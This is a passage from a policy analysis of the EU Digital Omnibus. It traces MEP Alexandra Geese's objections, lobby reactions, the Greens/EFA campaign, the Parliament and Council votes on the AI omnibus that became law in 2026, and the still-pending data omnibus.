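In its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), the Commission says it aims for compliance at a lower cost that "delivers on the same objectives". In the bill itself, it says it calibrated the measures to keep the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. Two weeks before the proposal's publication, Nestoras and Mantas (2025), in *EU Digital Omnibus*, also expected it to consolidate the rules and leave them as strict as before.

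This is a fair description of much of the package, such as the repeal of overlapping data laws and the single entry point for incident reports. It does not fit the proposed change to the definition of personal data, which would remove some data from the GDPR's scope. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique makes a similar distinction in *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), which accepts simplification as a legitimate aim but argues that several proposals go beyond cutting paperwork. The Commission's reply also answers only part of Geese's charge, because a change could leave protection intact and still help US companies most.

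Business groups on both sides of the Atlantic welcomed the package and asked for further changes. CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) called it "a promising first step" but too narrow, partly because it left the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act alone. AmCham EU, which represents US companies in Brussels, said it was a good starting point but did not go far enough in certain areas.

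This is weak evidence against Geese, since a lobby can benefit from a law and still want it to go further. CCIA's specific complaints are more informative. It warned against "overly prescriptive rules on consent or objection" in the GDPR, so its members evidently expected parts of the data omnibus to harm their interests. The advertising industry is also fighting the plan to reduce cookie banners, as Rudl reports in *Neues Bündnis will das Ende der Cookie-Banner einläuten* (2026).

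Some European business groups want looser data rules, which is a bigger problem for her argument. In June 2026, when the member states were backing away from the Commission's GDPR changes, the Swedish business confederation complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the states were abandoning the goal of competitiveness. It wanted clearer and more predictable rules, and feared that companies would instead have to rely more on non-binding guidance.

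Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, said in *EU Digital Package Falls Short for EU's Tech Manufacturers* (2025) that the changes to the Data Act and the AI Act were nowhere near enough, and that the Commission should have dealt with cybersecurity law more urgently. So at least some European companies see EU rules as a serious problem, even if their complaint is not always about the GDPR.

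### What Geese wants instead

Geese set out her alternative in a June 2026 interview with the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform models*. She wants the Commission to enforce existing EU laws, but says Europe also needs an industrial policy that invests in its own cloud services, AI and software.

Public procurement is central to her plan. She wants governments, which buy large amounts of software and cloud services, to spend more of that money on European companies, giving them reliable customers. In her newsletter she also called for a law that determines which clouds are secure and which sensitive data must stay in them. She criticised the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, for considering EU labels for US products, a practice she called "sovereignty-washing".

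EuroStack, the initiative she co-founded, extends this idea to the whole chain from chips and networks to cloud services, data and AI, with the aim of having European alternatives at as many levels as possible. In AI, she wants Europe to stop trying to catch up with US companies on generative models and concentrate on tools for industry, health care, transport and energy. Investment would follow an analysis of where Europe is already strong. *European Tech Sovereignty*, a paper from her group for which she is one of the responsible members, also combines strict enforcement with "massive public investment".

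In January 2026, in another interview with the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, *A shield without a sword*, she discussed the Commission's plan against disinformation and foreign interference, and again dependence on foreign technology. In June she said that a few large platforms decide whose views people see, which gives non-European governments a way to influence European opinion. Her case for European technology is therefore political as well as economic, and she could maintain it even if the omnibus helped European companies.

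Critics doubt that Europe should build so much itself. Mariniello has argued that it can gain most from AI by regulating it well and adopting the best technology available worldwide. Independence also costs money. In his policy brief, he cites a finding that banning Huawei's equipment for security reasons made 5G networks significantly more expensive to build. When the interviewer asked Geese in June what she would do with unlimited money, she gave no budget.

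Energy may be an even tighter limit. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Europe's digital pivot* calls it the biggest constraint on EuroStack, because data centres need a great deal of continuous power and European industry pays much more for electricity than its competitors. Geese's preference for specialised AI would reduce this problem if the models were small. But many specialised tools run on large general-purpose models, and a European hospital system built on a US model would still depend on a US company.

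## What did Geese and her allies do, and what became of the two bills?

In November 2025 Geese joined a broad campaign against the package, while colleagues in her group did the detailed work on both bills. In March 2026 she voted for Parliament's version of the AI omnibus, even though it postponed the high-risk rules. The bill became law that summer with the full delay and a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The data omnibus is still undecided, but the member states have agreed on a position that conflicts with hers on AI training.

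### The campaign after the leak

Drafts of the package leaked on 6 November 2025, and within a week three political groups in Parliament had written to the Commission to protest. The Social Democrats (S&D) wrote first, and Renew and the Greens/EFA followed on 12 November, according to Stieffatre's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan*.

Five Renew members, including the group's chair, Valérie Hayer, asked the Commission to withdraw whatever conflicted with fundamental rights and privacy. They objected most to the changes to the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, but also urged the Commission not to weaken its plans to control the riskiest AI systems. The agreement on AI had ended by June 2026, when Renew was complaining that the AI omnibus did not simplify enough.

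Ten members, including Geese and both presidents of the group, signed the Greens/EFA letter. They asked the Commission to "reverse course" and limit itself to clarifying duplicate requirements, giving companies better guidance and enforcing the law.

The letter addressed the best argument for delaying the high-risk rules, which is that the standards for complying with them were late. Geese left this argument out of her own press release a week later. The signatories replied that if late standards led to a delay, nobody would have a reason to finish them quickly, and those who had slowed the work would get what they wanted. This is a fair objection to an open-ended delay, but it is weaker against a delay with a final date, and it does not help a company that has to comply before the standards exist.

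The signatories also raised several points that Geese did not repeat in her press release:

- They wanted to keep the public registration of AI systems whose providers say they are not high-risk, and the duty to make sure that staff understand AI.
- They opposed making the EU's rules for data intermediaries voluntary. These are services that connect organisations that have data with others that want to use it. The Greens feared that large cloud companies would bundle such services with their own and make it harder for customers to leave.
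- They warned that the leaked text would allow tracking cookies without consent. The bill that the Commission published a week later kept the consent requirement for most cookies, so this objection fits the leak better than the proposal.

Shortly before publication, the Greens/EFA also proposed an independent Digital Enforcement Agency. Kim van Sparrentak, one of the group's negotiators, suggested a single agency for the largest companies, and clearer guidance and helpdesks for businesses. This would address a real problem, since national authorities have interpreted the GDPR differently. But the group did not explain how the agency would divide work with those authorities or with the Commission's AI Office.

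Outside Parliament, 127 civil society organisations criticised the leaked plans, according to Geese. Leïla Chaibi, a French member of The Left, planned a written question to the Commission about the influence of US technology lobbies on the package. Stieffatre reports that about thirty members from The Left, the Greens/EFA and S&D were to co-sign it, but does not name them.

Geese's known contributions to the campaign are her signature on the letter, her press release and her newsletter. She is not known to have tabled an amendment, given a speech or asked a parliamentary question on either bill. This is unsurprising because other Greens negotiated both texts, but it makes her influence on the details hard to trace.

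### The vote in March 2026

Parliament voted on the AI omnibus four times, twice in the two lead committees and twice in plenary. The March votes set its negotiating position, and the June votes approved the deal with the Council. The committee figures come from Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

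| Date in 2026 | Who voted | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | IMCO and LIBE committees | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Full Parliament | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | IMCO and LIBE committees | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Full Parliament | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) records that Geese and 37 other members of her group voted for Parliament's position on 26 March, while seven members voted against and three abstained. Nine of the ten signatories of the November letter voted in favour. The exception was Saskia Bricmont, one of the group's two coordinators in the LIBE committee. David Cormand, who followed the data omnibus for the Greens in another committee, also voted against.

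The Greens had reasons to vote for the text, which contained the ban on nudifier apps and reversed some of the changes they had criticised in November. Parliament voted 444 to 176 to delete the Commission's amendment on registration, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026). It also wanted to keep AI providers' duty to improve their staff's understanding of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

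But the text also postponed the high-risk rules, a delay that Geese had said compromised consumer rights "for short-term commercial gains". Her vote shows that she found the package acceptable overall at that stage, but it does not prove that she had changed her mind about the delay. Members vote on the whole bill, and in March they were only deciding what Parliament would ask for in the negotiations.

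The Left took a harder line and tabled five amendments for the plenary vote. Three concerned provisions that Geese had also objected to: the use of sensitive data to correct bias, real-world testing and the start date of the high-risk rules. Parliament rejected all five, and none of the four that went to a roll call won more than 90 votes. The Greens/EFA tabled no plenary amendments of their own. The Left cast 25 of the 45 votes against Parliament's position.

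### The AI omnibus becomes law

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. When Parliament debated it on 15 June, the Greens/EFA and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had not needed to reopen the AI Act, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Both groups still welcomed the nudifier ban. The right-wing Patriots for Europe tried to stop the deal with a procedural motion, which Parliament rejected by 468 votes to 135.

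The next day 35 Greens/EFA members voted for the deal, two voted against, nine abstained and seven did not vote, according to HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. These group totals don't show how Geese voted. The Left voted against the deal by 31 to 8.

The large number of abstentions is weak evidence of opposition to deregulation. Of the 174 members who abstained, 135 belonged to the three groups to the right of the EPP. The largest of these blocs, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), had said it would abstain because the bill simplified too little.

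The Council adopted the law on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The European Parliament's press release on its final vote describes the main changes.

The rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. In the Commission's proposal, these were only the latest possible dates. Companies now know when the rules will apply, but people must wait the full 16 or 12 months for the rules to protect them, even if the standards are finished sooner.

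AI in machines has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, which must ensure an equivalent level of health and safety. The manufacturer of an industrial robot, for example, no longer has to follow two overlapping sets of requirements. The Commission's bill amended two laws and did not include this change. The European Parliament (2026) text also amends the EU's machinery regulation.

**Safety components.** An AI function that only assists the user or improves a product's performance does not automatically make the product high-risk, provided its failure would not endanger health or safety.

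Companies may use personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system, but only where this is "strictly necessary". This restores the stricter test the EU's data protection authorities had asked for. Small mid-caps also get the relief Geese had opposed.

Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The law postponed this duty until 2 December 2026 for systems on sale before 2 August 2026.

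**Nudifier apps.** The law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A provider may sell a system that could produce such material only if the system has adequate safeguards. People and companies may not use AI to make it either. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

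In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban*, Van Sparrentak called the result "a Green win especially for women and children". She said the group had kept "the deregulation attempts by Big Tech to a minimum" and that European industry now had clarity about when the AI Act applies. Markéta Gregorová, the group's negotiator in LIBE, also defended the outcome by pointing to the ban.

The ban is a gain, and it would not exist without the omnibus that the Greens had opposed. But "to a minimum" is too generous, because the delay is as long as the Commission's proposal allowed and the exemption for machinery goes further than the Commission's bill. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises lawmakers for weakening the AI Act before its main safeguards fully applied.

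### The data omnibus in Parliament

The data omnibus met resistance from the start. In January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, presented it to the LIBE committee and said that a single contact point for reporting data losses would be a real improvement for companies. Ermert reports in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI* that almost all the groups criticised the proposals.

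The Greens and Social Democrats focused on the new definition of personal data. Marina Kaljurand, later one of the bill's two lead negotiators, questioned why AI companies should get special permission to use sensitive data and whether using personal data in AI models was automatically safer than in other software. Michael McNamara of Renew was astonished that the drafts reproduced big technology companies' proposals "article by article". Axel Voss of the EPP was more sympathetic to the Commission's aim of bringing the GDPR and the AI Act closer together, but he too doubted that the draft would create legal certainty.

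In February the ITRE committee, to which Geese belongs, chose Aura Salla of the EPP, a former Meta lobbyist, as its rapporteur. On 25 February, in a letter published by Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, Transparency International EU and other organisations asked the committee's group coordinators to withdraw her appointment. The committee did not replace her.

The objection is reasonable, because a rapporteur drafts the committee's position and Meta would gain from easier AI training on personal data. But her former job does not show how she handles the bill, and she shares the lead with Kaljurand, a Social Democrat. Her draft and amendments would be better evidence.

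In a June draft opinion, members of the internal market committee proposed reversing several of the Commission's changes and keeping existing protections for privacy, consumers and businesses (Tar, 2026, *Preserve privacy safeguards in Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers say*). The opinion does not bind LIBE and ITRE, the committees that lead on the bill.

By October, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the cookie rules. The privacy group noyb analysed them for its *Ranking* and gave each political group a score. The Greens/EFA scored +17, S&D and The Left +12 each, and the EPP −224.

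noyb seems to calculate each group's score by subtracting the number of amendments that weaken privacy from the number that strengthen it. In the *Data Privacy Ranking* on GDPR-OMNIBUS, noyb's website for the results, the Greens' score matches 25 strengthening amendments minus 8 weakening ones, with another 47 in between. A group's score therefore depends partly on how many amendments it tables, and a minor change counts as much as a major one. The Social Democrats had 37 privacy-friendly amendments, more than the Greens, but scored lower because noyb also counted 25 of theirs as harmful.

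The grades come from a campaign group that opposes most of the GDPR changes. Someone who thinks the GDPR burdens companies too much could read the same amendments as useful simplification. But the gap between the Greens and the EPP is so wide that it probably reflects a real disagreement, even if individual grades are disputable.

The EPP has the advantage in Parliament. According to HowTheyVote's June figures, S&D, Renew, the Greens/EFA and The Left together have 311 of 718 members, short of a majority, while the EPP and the three groups to its right have 377. The EPP could therefore pass a looser data omnibus without the Greens or the Social Democrats if it were willing to rely on the far right and could keep all four groups together. On the AI omnibus, it instead made a deal with S&D and Renew.

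### The member states' position

The critics at first made progress in the Council. In March 2026, under Cyprus's presidency, a first compromise text dropped several of the Commission's changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules. EDRi welcomed this but warned that the provisions on AI and on access to people's devices were still unresolved, and it kept calling for the whole package to be rejected.

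Ireland took over the presidency in July, and the text moved back towards the Commission's version. In September noyb published *AI*, a criticism of a leaked Irish draft. It accused the presidency of putting AI companies' interest in profit above Europeans' fundamental rights, and called the plan "digital expropriation". That is a campaigner's phrase, but the complaint concerns a real legal question, because the balancing test for legitimate interest means much less if the law favours one side in advance.

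On 21 October, the member states agreed on the Council's position on the bill. They want to open up personal data for AI training and better protect trade secrets, according to the news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The site concludes that the Council's position would make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection.

Geese's group can still try to change the text in Parliament before the trilogue negotiations. Critics have also turned to the effects on workers. In mid-November netzpolitik.org reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Under the proposal, a company could try to refuse such a request as an abuse, on the grounds that the driver wanted the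 data for a labour dispute rather than for data protection.
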